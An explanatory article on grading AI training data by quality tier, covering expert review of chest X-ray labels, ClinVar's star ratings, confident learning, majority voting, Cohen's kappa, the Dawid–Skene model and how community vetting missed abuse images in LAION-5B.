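# Data quality tiers for AI: community vetting, expert review and benchmark certification before critical use

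## What is a data quality tier, and what errors is it meant to keep out?

A data quality tier is a grade that records which checks a dataset, a record or a model's output has passed, and so what people may use it for. AI developers want such grades because a model learns the mistakes in its training data, and nobody has the resources to check millions of records with equal care. Errors matter most in critical use, where they can seriously harm someone's health, safety, rights or livelihood.

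*VinDr-CXR* (Nguyen, Lam and colleagues, 2022) shows the kinds of checks a record can go through before it is graded. The paper describes a public dataset of 18,000 chest X-rays drawn from more than 100,000 raw files at two large Vietnamese hospitals. A script deleted any patient name, date of birth or ID from the files, a second program removed any writing visible in the images, and people checked the results before they left the hospital. A small neural network then discarded unsuitable files, such as side views, poor-quality scans, pictures of other body parts and X-rays of children. Ten readers went through the images case by case and still found a few that the programs had missed.

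These steps cleaned the file but did not establish what it showed. That required *expert review*, or checking by people with demonstrated knowledge of the subject. Here the experts were 17 certified radiologists, each with at least eight years of experience. They drew boxes around 22 kinds of finding on the images and chose among six overall impressions, one of which was "no finding". Three radiologists labeled each of the 15,000 training images without seeing one another's answers, and the dataset keeps all three sets of marks, including disagreements. For each of the 3,000 test images, two radiologists with more experience also reviewed the work of the initial three, discussed the disagreements and settled on one answer. This is called *adjudication*. The test labels therefore deserve a higher grade than the training labels, though the images came from the same archives.

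In *community vetting*, many contributors or users, who need no proven expertise, check items through flags, votes or repeated labelling. Nguyen and colleagues did not use it, since they did not ask the public to label anything. In *AI-assisted review*, a model flags suspected errors and people decide on them. *Benchmark certification* is approval based on a model or dataset reaching a stated result on a fixed test. A hospital would be relying on it if it accepted a diagnostic program because the program scored, say, 90% on the 3,000 test images. Any chain of checks misses some errors, and the *residual error rate* is the share of items still defective at the end.

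No standard scheme combines community vetting, expert review and benchmark certification. They are a common pattern, and people who publish grading schemes choose which parts to use. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025) found that the forms AI conferences ask authors to fill in about their datasets describe the data without measuring its quality. EU law calls for a quality label for health data, but the team designing it found no existing framework that covered every category of health data and also fitted the law, according to CORDIS's *Quality, Utility and Maturity Measured*. The team also reviewed 66 open-source tools for checking data quality and surveyed 27 institutions in 13 countries, according to CESSDA's *New Report from QUANTUM Reveals Fragmented Data Quality Landscape* (2026). Without a shared standard, grades do not translate from one scheme to another.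 Four stars in ClinVar, a public database of genetic variants, and level L3 in the L0–L4 framework of *Data Science and Technology Towards AGI Part I* (2026) are both near the top of their scales but have little else in common.

### Who checked it, how useful it is, what use is allowed

A grade can record who checked an item, how useful the item is for training, or what use its owner permits. People confuse these, but an item can easily rate high on one and low on another.

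DataRubrics, the scheme that Winata and colleagues propose for rating dataset papers, has a separate heading for who checked the data. The options are a single expert, multiple experts, a single non-expert, multiple non-experts, an AI model, an automatic process such as a rule or formula, or nobody. A dataset can fall under several at once. If a paper gives no information about its data reviewers, they count as non-experts, which is a sensible default. The term "expert" also covers members of the group that the data concerns. The options are not ranked, and Winata and colleagues stress that human labels are not automatically good or synthetic data automatically bad.

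The DataRubrics study gives a reason not to read too much into a reviewer's credentials. Domain experts applied DataRubrics to 100 papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and a second expert corrected each set of answers. The researchers then rechecked 100 of the resulting data points with the help of a language model's output and found that 26% were still wrong after both rounds of expert review. Many of the mistakes were about whether people or a model had written a dataset's annotations. The sample is small and the task fiddly, so the figure should not be generalized to other settings.

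A quality tier can also reflect how useful data is for training. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) takes most of its web text from Nemotron-CC, a collection already sorted into High, Medium-High and Medium quality. It repeats the highest tier several times in training and leaves out the large Medium pools. The "High" label here determines how often a document is used in training and doesn't mean that anyone verified its facts. DataRubrics has a "task utility" heading, but it records only the role a dataset plays (pre-training, fine-tuning, evaluation or a knowledge base to consult), not how well the dataset serves that role.

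Permission to use a dataset is another separate matter. Anyone who downloads the Vietnamese X-rays must agree to use them only for research and education, even if five radiologists agree perfectly on the labels. Some publishers now provide such terms in a form that software can read. Version 1.1 of Croissant, a format for describing datasets, can include these permissions, according to the Open Data Institute (ODI).

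The AI Alliance, a consortium of companies and research bodies, mixes these things in a way that repays a closer look. Its draft rules for contributors, the AI Alliance's *Dataset Specification*, name three levels, which it warns may change:

- *Raw* is the dataset as submitted. The main requirement is unambiguous provenance, meaning a clear record of where the data came from and who had the right to share it.
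- *Filtered* is a raw dataset after a processing pipeline has removed duplicates, objectionable content and the like.
- *Structured* is a filtered dataset in a form better suited to training or retrieval, for example PDFs converted to JSON, a plain format that programs read easily.

The AI Alliance's *How We Process Datasets* lists planned checks that include removing personal information, text under restrictive licences, and material that also appears in public benchmarks. None of the listed checks involves a person with subject knowledge assessing whether the content is true. This is consistent with the programme's aim, since the AI Alliance's announcement, *Open Trusted Data Initiative OTDI*, uses "trusted" to mean that provenance and governance are clear. Moving data from the "raw" level to "structured" doesn't make it more correct, because a wrong dosage in a PDF remains wrong after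 conversion to JSON. The lowest level can also be the right one for some uses. The AI Alliance's example is a raw dataset containing hate speech, which suits researchers building hate-speech detectors but which the developer of a general model may prefer to avoid.

The European health label is meant to combine several of these meanings. The law defines it as a diagram with a scale "describing the data quality and conditions of use of a dataset", as quoted in slides by Małgorzata Wilińska of the University of Vienna. The design team has to cover technical quality, likely usefulness and the maturity of the organisation holding the data. With a single label, a strong mark on one of these may hide a weak mark on another. A follow-up proposal, *Towards Fitness-for-purpose assessment in HealthData@EU* (2026), would add the judgements of people who have used a dataset for a given purpose, which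 suggests that the holder's own grade is not enough.

### Six kinds of error

Checks differ in what they can detect, so it helps to have the errors apart before asking which check finds which.

A *wrong label* is an incorrect answer attached to a sound item. MedCalc-Bench, a widely used medical benchmark, pairs a patient note with a question such as "What is the patient's HAS-BLED score?" (a measure of bleeding risk) and a reference answer. One language model matched notes to questions, another extracted the relevant values from each note, and a script computed the score. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, audited the 1,047 test answers and judged at least 27% of them likely to be wrong or impossible to compute from the note. That estimate rests mostly on votes by AI agents, though physicians reviewed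 50 heavily disputed cases. On cases labelled by physicians, a model trained on the recomputed answers was 13.5 percentage points more accurate than one trained on the originals. Nobody measured what this gain would do for patients.

X-ray collections have the same problem when software assigns the labels by reading radiologists' written reports. *Domain Shift Analysis in Chest Radiographs Classification* compares two such programs on one large American collection and reports a 39.1% disagreement rate for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart).

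A *false statement* is an untruth in the text itself. It is usually called a *hallucination* when a language model states it fluently, as is a claim by the model that its source does not support. Ye and colleagues list hallucinated patient values among the ways a MedCalc-Bench answer can go wrong. The model reports a value that is not in the note, and the script calculates correctly from that value but produces a wrong label.

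Another kind of error is the *ambiguous question*, which has no single right answer as written. A note may omit the time of a measurement, or two versions of a clinical guideline may score the same patient differently. Ye and colleagues allowed their agents and physicians to answer "N/A". Without that option, a reviewer has to guess at a precise answer, and several reviewers may well make the same guess. Dataset builders also often average out disagreements over such questions or drop the questions altogether. *Data Excellence for AI*, an earlier Google Research paper, criticises this practice because ambiguous cases still occur in the world.

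Dropping them produces the next problem, *missing coverage*. Coverage is how far a dataset contains the kinds of case that will occur in use. The Vietnamese dataset excludes children by design. By majority vote of the radiologists, edema (here, fluid in the lungs) appears once among the 15,000 training images and not at all among the 3,000 test images, so even a perfect test score would give no evidence of how a program handles edema. For a program trained on this dataset, a scan showing edema is close to an *out-of-distribution input*, one of a kind that was absent or rare in the training data. Checking the existing labels more carefully would not fix this, because the dataset lacks the images needed.

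*Leakage* means that test material has entered the training data, so a model can score well by remembering it. Leakage can be indirect, as when scans of the same patient appear in both the training and test sets. The Vietnamese dataset has no patient identifiers, so *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification* does not split its training images further, because doing so might have separated two scans of one patient. A related error is a test question that contains its own answer. Kim (2026), in *The Conversations Beneath the Code*, cites an audit of SWE-bench, a test of whether AI systems can repair real software, which found that the problem description contained the solution in 32.67% of the successful repairs. When the auditors removed those cases and others with weak tests, the success rate fell from 12.47% to 3.97%.

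*Deliberate tampering*, often called data poisoning, means planting or altering records so that a model learns an error the attacker has chosen. Unlike the errors above, which are accidental, tampering is done by someone who can study the checks and write records that pass them.

### Good items, bad dataset

Missing coverage shows that a dataset can fail even when every record in it is fine. Sang Michael Xie's *What is data quality?* makes the argument more generally. Suppose every document on the web gets a quality score, and the web holds a million copies of the highest-scoring one. Someone who picks the million documents with the highest scores will get the same document a million times. Removing duplicates fixes this case, but a score given to each document separately still doesn't reflect what else is in the collection.

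The obvious repair is to score whole datasets: train a model on dataset D, test it on the tasks of interest, and let the result be D's quality. Xie finds this too sensitive to luck, because two samples from the same source will give somewhat different results. He would rather assign quality to the process that generates the data, such as a particular crawl with a particular filter. In symbols, for a process P and a budget b of data and computing power,

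Quality(P, b) = the average of DatasetQuality(D) over datasets D that P produces at budget b.

The budget matters because a sensible developer filters data more strictly when there is room for less of it. The comparison is valid only if the model design and training method also stay fixed.

On this definition, data is good only relative to its intended tasks. That seems right, and it explains why a grade earned for one purpose may be worthless for another. In practice, though, the intended tasks become a set of benchmarks, and Xie concedes that choosing data by its effect on a benchmark is itself a form of leakage. He worries about this less than most, because he thinks the real test is people using the model, and he recommends holding back some benchmarks that played no part in the choice. *Data Excellence for AI* argues more firmly against treating a model's performance as a stand-in for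 the quality of its data, since a model can closely fit a dataset that represents the world badly. This stricter view is safer for critical use, because a false statement about a rare drug interaction may not lower any benchmark score, and by Xie's measure it would then barely count as a defect.

Kim's paper proposes four levels of evidence that take both ideas into account. It is a position paper by a single independent researcher and reports no experiments. It concerns training data for programming agents, but the levels apply to other kinds of data too. At the item level, automatic checks test whether the code runs and whether the problem description gives away the solution. At the corpus level, the producer counts what the dataset contains and searches it for overlap with known benchmarks. At the training level, the producer trains a small model on the data and looks for damage as well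 as improvement, since data can teach a model a format while weakening an ability. At the out-of-sample level, the producer records in advance what scores a buyer's model will reach, and the buyer tests the prediction on material the producer has never seen. Kim claims that a corpus can be useless even when its items are 99% correct, which is a less extreme version of the million-copies problem. Her example is a collection in which 80% of the bugs come from web software written in Python, regardless of what the buyer wants to build.

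Reviewers can mostly find wrong labels, false statements and ambiguous questions by checking one item at a time. Gaps in coverage show up only in counts across the whole dataset, and leakage usually only in a comparison with the test set. Poisoned records may look harmless until someone trains a model on them, and perhaps even then. By this measure, the Vietnamese X-rays have strong item-level evidence, and Nguyen and colleagues report the corpus-level counts candidly, including the single case of edema. To provide Kim's strongest kind of evidence, they would have to predict how a model trained on their images will score on another hospital's private X-rays, and then have that hospital test the prediction. Even a correct prediction would not show how many patients got the right diagnosis because of the model.

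## How does a record move up from one tier to the next?

A record moves up when it passes the check that the next tier requires. Projects differ in which checks they use and in what order, but a full pipeline would usually start with a provenance check and automated checks, continue with community vetting and expert review, and finish with a test on a fixed benchmark and release for a named use. The pipeline also needs a way to demote records that turn out to be wrong.

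A dataset of 100,000 questions and answers about medicines might include a record that gives the maximum daily dose of a painkiller. It makes sense to check provenance first, because if nobody knows which leaflet or website the dose came from, later reviewers have nothing to compare it with. Automated checks come next because they take almost no effort per record. A script can reject a duplicate, an empty answer or a dose without a unit, but it will pass a wrong dose that looks plausible.

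During community vetting, a contributor may flag a record because its question is about children but its answer gives the adult dose. The project needs a rule for weighing that flag against other people's votes. A pharmacist then compares the dose with current guidance. If a second pharmacist disagrees, the record goes to adjudication.

Developers can only run the benchmark test on a whole batch of records, by training a model on the batch and checking whether the model reaches the required score. A pass is evidence about the batch but very weak evidence about any one record, because one wrong dose among 100,000 answers will hardly change the score.

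The project then releases the data for a named use, such as training a model that drafts answers for pharmacists to check. Otherwise, people may treat "approved" data as approved for everything, including a system that sets doses with no pharmacist involved. If someone later finds that the dose is wrong, or if the guidance changes, the record should lose its tier, but this only helps if the project can also reach the people who already have a copy.

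Reviewers may repair a record instead of rejecting it. The repaired version should go back through the checks, because a repair can introduce a new mistake.

### How many defects get through

Suppose that 8,000 of the 100,000 records are defective. Automated checks catch 30% of the defects that reach them, community vetting catches 50% and expert review 70%. The three stages also wrongly reject 1%, 3% and 2% of the good records that reach them. These figures are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

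| After this stage | Defective records left | Good records left |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 8,000 | 92,000 |
| Automated checks | 5,600 | 91,080 |
| Community vetting | 2,800 | 88,348 |
| Expert review | 840 | 86,581 |

Three mediocre checks have cut the error rate from 8% to just under 1% (840 ÷ (840 + 86,581)), which is why people like pipelines. But the checks also threw out 5,419 good records, 43% of everything they rejected. If reviewers tend to reject what looks odd to them, many of those records will concern rare drugs or unusual patients, so the dataset will become more accurate overall but cover these cases less well.

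The calculation assumes that the stages are independent, so that community vetting catches half of what the scripts missed and the experts catch 70% of what the community missed. Suppose instead that 2,000 of the 8,000 defects are invisible to every stage, perhaps because the contributors and pharmacists all use a popular reference book that contains misprints. The catch rates still hold for the other 6,000 defects, of which 630 get through. That leaves 2,630 defects in total, a residual error rate of about 3%.

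Adding another check of the same sort doesn't help much. Suppose a second panel of pharmacists catches 70% of the remaining visible defects. If the stages were fully independent, the panel would reduce the 840 defects to 252. With the shared blind spot, it removes 441 and leaves 2,189, so the error rate is still about 2.5%. A weaker check that compares doses with a different source would remove 600, even if it caught only 30% of the misprints and no other defects. A project that already has two or three decent checks should therefore look for one that fails in a different way, even if it catches less overall.

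Projects can easily overlook a blind spot when they measure their own catch rates. They commonly do this by planting records with known answers and checking how reviewers handle them. MIT's *Dataset Creation and Curation*, a set of course notes, calls this the gold standard for finding labellers who are inaccurate or copy one another. But someone has to know the right answer before planting a record, so the planted errors are nearly always visible ones. In the example, the project would measure catch rates of 30%, 50% and 70% and calculate a residual error rate of 1%, which is a third of the true rate.

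### Confident learning

The earlier stages do little to reduce the experts' workload. In the example, 91,148 records still reach them. At three minutes each, one pharmacist would need more than 4,500 hours to review them, or over two years of full-time work. Many projects therefore use AI-assisted review.

*Confident Learning* (2019) sets out a widely used way to find suspect labels in a dataset where each item has one label from a fixed list. It uses the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible label, and works as follows:

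1. Split the data into parts. Train a model on all parts but one, have it predict the labels in the part left out, and repeat until every item has a prediction from a model that never saw that item's label.
2. Set a threshold for each label. For label j, the threshold t(j) is the average probability that the model gives to j across all the items that carry label j.
3. Look for items where the probability of some other label reaches that label's threshold. If several labels qualify, take the most probable one. These items are the suspects.
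4. Count how many items with label i look as if they belong under label j, for every pair of labels, and scale the counts to the size of the dataset. The result is an estimate of the joint distribution of given and true labels, in other words how often each kind of mix-up occurs.

Suppose the labels are "dog" and "wolf". The model gives "dog" an average probability of 0.9 on photos labelled "dog", but it gives "wolf" an average of only 0.6 on photos labelled "wolf", because wolves are harder for it to identify. These averages serve as the thresholds. A photo labelled "dog" to which the model gives a 0.7 probability of "wolf" is suspected of being mislabelled, since 0.7 is above the threshold for wolves. A photo labelled "wolf" with a 0.7 probability of "dog" is not, because 0.7 is below the threshold for dogs. A single cut-off would treat the two photos alike.

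The method became well known through an audit of test data. Northcutt and colleagues (2021) applied it to the test sets of ten popular benchmarks in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, then had people check the labels it flagged. They estimated that at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average. The true rate could be higher because people did not check for errors the method had missed. Until then, researchers had paid more attention to errors in training labels and had mostly trusted test labels.

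When Northcutt and colleagues removed or corrected the wrong labels, the ranking of models on the benchmarks stayed the same, so the errors did less practical damage than the paper's title suggests. The instability in the title concerns data with a higher share of wrong labels, where a smaller model could overtake a larger one once the labels were corrected. The audit is out of date as a description of benchmarks, but people still use its procedure, in which a model flags suspect labels and people judge them.

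Confident learning can also miss labelling errors because the model learns from the labels it is meant to check. If the labellers called every wolf in the snow a dog, the model will probably do the same and give "dog" a high probability. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) tried the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and found that the errors it flagged did not match well with those people recognised. A project that deletes every flagged item without checking it may throw out correct but difficult cases and keep errors a person would have spotted.

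### Auditing what has passed

A project can also estimate its residual error rate by having people carefully check a random sample of the records that passed every stage. Suppose they check 300 records and find no errors. The true error rate is probably not zero, but it is unlikely to be high. If the rate were p, the chance of finding no errors would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. At an error rate of 1%, that chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and at higher rates it is smaller. Statisticians therefore call 1% the 95% upper bound on the error rate.

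When checkers find no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is roughly three divided by the sample size. To get the bound down to 0.1%, they would need to check about 3,000 records without finding an error. If they find one error in 300, the bound rises to about 1.6%. Even if they find none in 300, the bound is 1%, which allows about 870 wrong answers about medicines among the 87,421 records that survived the pipeline.

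The bound applies only to a random sample of everything that passed, and it does not hold if a project keeps drawing new samples until one is clean. A clean sample also shows little about small groups. If doses for newborn babies make up 1% of the data, a sample of 300 will contain about three of them, so a developer who wants to use the data for newborns needs a separate sample of those doses.

The audit can also miss errors that appear in the auditors' own sources. In the example with independent stages, 300 random records would contain about three errors. In the example with the misprinted book, they would contain about nine, but auditors who rely on the same book would notice only about two, so the dataset with three times as many errors would look slightly better. To avoid this, the auditors need evidence that earlier reviewers didn't use, such as the original clinical trials.

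### ClinVar's stars

ClinVar, the public archive of genetic variants (differences in people's DNA), uses a tier system of this sort. Laboratories, researchers and expert groups classify a variant as pathogenic (disease-causing), likely pathogenic, of uncertain significance, likely benign or benign. ClinVar combines their submissions and gives the record zero to four gold stars.

| Stars | What the record needs |
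|---|---|
| 0 | A submission with no classification, or a classification without the submitter's criteria and supporting evidence (or a public contact) |
| 1 | One submitter who provides criteria and evidence (or a public contact), or several who do so but disagree |
| 2 | Several such submitters who agree |
| 3 | A classification by an approved expert panel |
| 4 | A classification from a practice guideline |

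The stars show how much review a classification has had, not how likely the variant is to cause disease. A variant can have two stars and the label "uncertain significance", which means that several submitters agree that it is not yet known whether the variant causes disease.

To earn the first star, a submitter mainly has to publish its general rules for classifying variants. It can give a contact address in place of its evidence on a particular variant. The second star requires agreement between submitters, but ClinVar would count two laboratories as agreeing even if both relied on the same mistaken article. A group has to apply for the third and fourth stars, and ClinVar asks expert panels to disclose financial conflicts of interest.

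Even within ClinVar, the same number of stars can have two meanings. For the clinical impact of variants in tumours, two stars require several submitters but, unlike for inherited disease, no agreement among them. This is reasonable because a variant may matter for one cancer or treatment and not for another, but a user who assumes that the submitters agree will overrate the record.

ClinVar users can set their own standard for a specific use. *ClinVar Database Evolution and Impact on Potential Pathogenic Germline Variant Reporting* describes a tumour-testing report that also alerts doctors to possibly inherited variants. The report counts a variant as pathogenic or likely pathogenic only if at least two submitters or an expert panel classified it that way. Across the 24 genes concerned, the number of variants meeting this standard grew by 43% between March 2022 and March 2024. A report from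 2022 may therefore lack a warning that the same DNA would have triggered two years later.

### How often classifications change

There is little evidence on change at each star level. The closest comes from Xiang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Reinterpretation of common pathogenic variants in ClinVar revealed a high proportion of downgrades*. They had two reviewers use professional guidelines to classify again 217 variants that ClinVar listed as pathogenic or likely pathogenic, with no conflict between submitters. They concluded that 72 of the 102 zero-star variants (71%), 15 of the 49 one-star variants (31%) and none of the 66 two-star variants should be downgraded to uncertain or benign. They left out variants with three or four stars.

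The gradient is steep, but these percentages do not apply to ClinVar as a whole. Xiang and colleagues deliberately chose variants that are common in at least one population, which are unlikely to cause a rare disease. Star rating is also confounded with age. Of the classifications from 2014 or earlier, 67% deserved a downgrade, compared with 23% of the later ones. The reviewers had no access to the laboratories' unpublished evidence, so some of the downgrades may be mistakes. By the audit arithmetic above, finding no downgrades among 66 variants is still consistent with a true rate of more than 4%.

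Larger studies do not give a separate rate for each star level. Harrison and Rehm (2019), in *Is 'likely pathogenic' really 90% likely?*, followed 571,850 classifications submitted from 2016 to mid-2019 and found that the submitters had changed only 0.79% of them. Just 19 moved between the pathogenic and benign sides. Ruscheinski, Reimler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Analyzing the Reclassification Dynamics of ClinVar Variants*, found that about 6% of 1.5 million variants had ever changed category. This figure is higher partly because a variant's overall category can change when a new laboratory disagrees, even if the first laboratory never revises its entry.

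Sharo, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *ClinVar and HGMD genomic variant classification accuracy has improved over time*, found that 34% of 4,917 pathogenic or likely pathogenic variants changed star rating or category. The variants were in genes linked to metabolic disorders that doctors screen for at birth. Most of the changes were promotions, typically from one star to two. Only 8% of the variants moved towards weaker evidence, most often from one star to "conflicting".

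A database may have a low rate of change because nobody is rechecking its entries, rather than because they are accurate. Sharo and colleagues compared ClinVar with the Human Gene Mutation Database (HGMD), a commercial database whose staff collect variants from published papers. HGMD had changed only 0.8% of its entries for these disorders. To test which database was more accurate, the researchers took the genomes of 2,504 adults who were healthy enough to give consent and counted how many should have had one of the disorders according to each database. The disorders are so rare that the expected number was less than one. In 2020, ClinVar's classifications implied that one person was affected, while HGMD's implied 157, including the entries that HGMD itself marks as less certain.

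### When a classification turns out to be wrong

A variant in the gene *MMAB* shows how a record gets demoted. It entered ClinVar as pathogenic in 2016 through a partly automated process, based on two articles that described two patients with a severe metabolic disorder. Larger population databases then showed that about 1% of the copies of this gene in people of African ancestry carry the variant. If two copies caused the disease, about 1 in 10,000 people of African ancestry (1% × 1%) would be born with it. The disease affects fewer than 1 in 50,000 births, and doctors have not seen more of it in that group. Later laboratories classified the variant as uncertain or benign. The population data exposed an error that a second reader of the same two articles might well have repeated, because the first submitter's reasoning was understandable at the time.

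In ClinVar, a submission with more stars overrides one with fewer, so an expert panel can overrule any number of laboratories. But a majority isn't enough to settle a conflict between laboratories of equal rank. Sharo and colleagues describe a variant that five submitters had called benign or likely benign and one had called uncertain in 2017. ClinVar still listed it as conflicting, and would continue to until the lone submitter revised its entry or an expert panel stepped in. They call such leftovers "zombie" classifications. Ruscheinski and colleagues found that variants enter the conflicting category more readily than they leave it, so the backlog will grow if nothing changes. ClinVar can also demote a doubtful entry directly while keeping it on the record, since ClinGen's *Review Status* lists "flagged submission" among the zero-star grades.

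An uncorrected error can contribute to others, because the professional guidelines let a laboratory cite a known pathogenic variant as evidence about a similar new one. Developers also train and test AI tools on ClinVar, and the meaning of its stars can change when they copy the ratings. *Enhancing missense variant classification in predicted intrinsically disordered regions* reports a model's results separately for 292 one-star, 100 two-star and 29 three-star variants, but its one-star group also includes variants with no stars in ClinVar. *PRESCOTT*, which presents another prediction tool, describes zero-star variants as having no interpretation, although many have one and lack only the criteria behind it.

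Corrections can also fail to reach patients. *Imprecision medicine* examined the records of 5,158 patients who had genetic tests between 2015 and 2024 and found that at least 1.6% of the classifications used in their care were out of date compared with ClinVar. In 26 cases, the testing laboratory had updated ClinVar but nobody had told the patient.

### What the FDA recognised in 2018

Many of ClinVar's three-star classifications come from the Clinical Genome Resource (ClinGen), a publicly funded consortium that sets up expert panels for particular genes and diseases. In December 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may market certain genetic tests, recognised ClinGen's expert classifications as valid scientific evidence. A company applying to sell a test must show that the variants it detects are linked to the disease. According to the FDA's announcement,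 the company can now cite ClinGen's data to show this without first proving that the database is reliable.

The FDA's *Genetic Database Recognition Decision Summary for ClinGen Expert Curated Human Variant Data* limits the permission to inherited variants that are very likely to cause disease in the people who carry them. The permission does not extend to the rest of ClinVar, and the company still needs the FDA's authorisation for the test itself. The FDA reviewed ClinGen's procedures and the work of three panels rather than every classification, and judged that the other panels could be expected to work in the same way.

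Those procedures address several of the weaknesses described above. At least two reviewers assess each variant, and a classification needs a majority of the panel. Without a majority, the panel leaves the variant unclassified or chooses the more cautious category. The panel reassesses "likely pathogenic" and "uncertain" variants every two years, and a panel that falls behind may lose its status. If another laboratory submits a conflicting classification that would matter for patients, the panel has three months to contact that laboratory, and any change to the panel's own classification must appear in ClinVar within a month.

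All this takes a lot of expert time, and few genes have received it. Sharo and colleagues found that panels had reviewed ten or more variants in only 41 of the more than 3,000 genes linked to single-gene diseases. For most variants, two stars was the highest grade available.

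## What does community vetting catch, and what does it miss?

Expert panels have reviewed only a small part of ClinVar, and most datasets have no expert panel. Community vetting spreads the work among more people, usually in one of three ways. In open flagging, the publisher releases the data and anyone who spots a mistake can report it. In voting, users give their own answer or back someone else's, and a rule turns the votes into a grade. In repeated labelling, the project gives the same item to several labellers and combines their answers.

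Flagging takes the least effort because the project doesn't have to organise anyone. It suits mistakes people run into in ordinary use, such as the wrong answers users found in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard questions for AI models. But an item may have no flags either because it is correct or because nobody has looked at it.

### LAION-5B

In 2022 LAION, a German non-profit, released LAION-5B, a list of about 5.85 billion links to web images, with captions. Anyone could download it, and developers used parts of it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that the list linked to 3,226 suspected images of child sexual abuse. Outside organisations confirmed about 1,000 of them. LAION withdrew the dataset and, in August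 2024, published a cleaned version.

The dataset had been public for well over a year and a half, but that doesn't mean anyone had inspected it. One person viewing one image per second without breaks would need 185 years to see everything on the list. Most users processed the dataset with programs and never looked at more than a tiny share of it.

Volunteers could not legally have done this check in most countries, because viewing or storing abuse images is a crime. Thiel relied largely on comparing digital fingerprints of the images with those of known abuse images, using a service open only to approved organisations. That method mostly finds images that someone has already reported, so the true number was probably higher.

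### Majority votes

With repeated labelling, a project at least knows that somebody looked at each item. The simplest way to combine the answers is a majority vote. Suppose five people judge whether an online comment is abusive. Each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.942

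The terms are the probabilities that exactly three, four and five labellers are right, and the 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose three and four labellers from five. A majority vote of five mediocre labellers is therefore right 94.2% of the time.

Now suppose that all five labellers make all their mistakes because they think a certain slur is harmless. They are then wrong about the same fifth of the comments, so the majority is right only 80% of the time. Adding another thousand labellers with the same misconception would not raise that figure.

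Majority voting can reduce accuracy on hard items. If five labellers each have a 40% chance of judging a tricky comment correctly, the majority is right only 31.7% of the time. A dataset can therefore have high average accuracy while its errors are concentrated in the difficult cases, which are often the ones that matter in critical use.

Labellers who use language models are likely to share mistakes. Suppose two of the five paste each comment into the same model and copy its answer, and the model is also right 80% of the time. The majority's accuracy falls to 89.6%, the same as with three independent labellers. If three copy the model, their votes always decide the result, and accuracy falls to 80%, a single labeller's accuracy.

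Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that 33–46% of the online workers they hired to summarise medical abstracts had used a language model. The share may be lower for labelling, because ticking a box is less tempting to hand over than writing a summary. But models have become much better and easier to use since 2023, which could push the share up.

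### Cohen's kappa

A project can check whether its labellers agree, but usually not whether they are right. Raw agreement is misleading when one answer is much more common than the others. If two labellers each mark a random 10% of comments as abusive, they will still agree on 82% of comments (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), mostly because both say "fine".

Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

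κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If the two labellers agree on 90% of comments and chance alone would produce 82% agreement, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or only 0.44.

Even a perfect kappa does not show that the labels are correct. If half of the comments given to the two groups of five labellers above are abusive, two independent labellers agree 68% of the time, when both are right or both are wrong (0.8² + 0.2²). They would agree 50% of the time by chance, so their kappa is 0.36. The labellers who share a misconception always agree, so their kappa is 1. A project that chose the group with the higher kappa would get majority labels that are right 80% of the time instead of 94.2%.

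Kappa is still worth calculating because a low value often means that the instructions are unclear, the labellers are careless or the question has no single answer. But a high value shows only that the labellers agree with one another.

### The Dawid–Skene model

A majority vote gives a careful labeller and a careless one the same weight. The Dawid–Skene model, which two statisticians published in 1979, instead estimates how reliable each labeller is, and it can do so without knowing any of the right answers. Each labeller gets a table of error rates, which records how often they give each possible answer for each possible true label. The usual procedure is:

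1. Guess the true label of every item, for example by majority vote.
2. Compare each labeller's answers with the guessed labels and fill in that labeller's table.
3. Use the tables to recalculate how probable each label is for every item, so that reliable labellers count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

In step 3, the probability that the true label of an item is k is proportional to

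π(k) × C₁(k, y₁) × C₂(k, y₂) × …

Here π(k) is how common label k is overall, and C₁(k, y₁) is how often labeller 1 answers y₁ when the true label is k.

Suppose abusive and harmless comments are equally common. Ann is right 95% of the time, while Ben and Carla are right 60% of the time. Ann calls a comment abusive, and the other two call it harmless. The score for "abusive" is 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.152, and the score for "harmless" is 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018. The model therefore gives "abusive" a probability of 89% (0.152 ÷ 0.170), even though Ben and Carla outvote Ann.

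The tables also account for one-sided labellers. Someone who calls every comment harmless gives that answer 100% of the time, whether or not the comment is harmful, so their vote multiplies both scores by 1 and has no effect.

The course notes from MIT point out several weaknesses in the model. Each labeller's table has 10,000 entries when there are 100 possible labels, and few people label enough items to fill it reliably. The model can't do much with an item whose only label comes from an unreliable labeller, and it ignores the item's content. CROWDLAB, a later method that the notes describe, addresses the last two problems by also using a trained classifier's predictions, and relies on them more when an item has few labels.

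The more serious weakness is the model's assumption that labellers make mistakes independently. If four of five labellers share a misconception, the majority vote in step 1 produces the wrong answer. Step 2 then rates the fifth labeller, who was right, as unreliable, and step 3 reduces their influence. The model therefore assigns higher confidence to the wrong answer than a simple vote would. A few items with known answers can break this loop, but only if they test the misconception.

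### iNaturalist's "Research Grade"

iNaturalist is a website and app where people post photos or sound recordings of wild plants, animals and fungi, and other users identify the species. Its top grade, "Research Grade", is a quality tier based on votes. According to iNaturalist's *What is the Data Quality Assessment and how do observations qualify*, a record normally needs a date, a location, a photo or recording, and agreement on the species among more than two-thirds of the people who identified it. Two matching identifications are enough, and one can come from the person who posted the photo.

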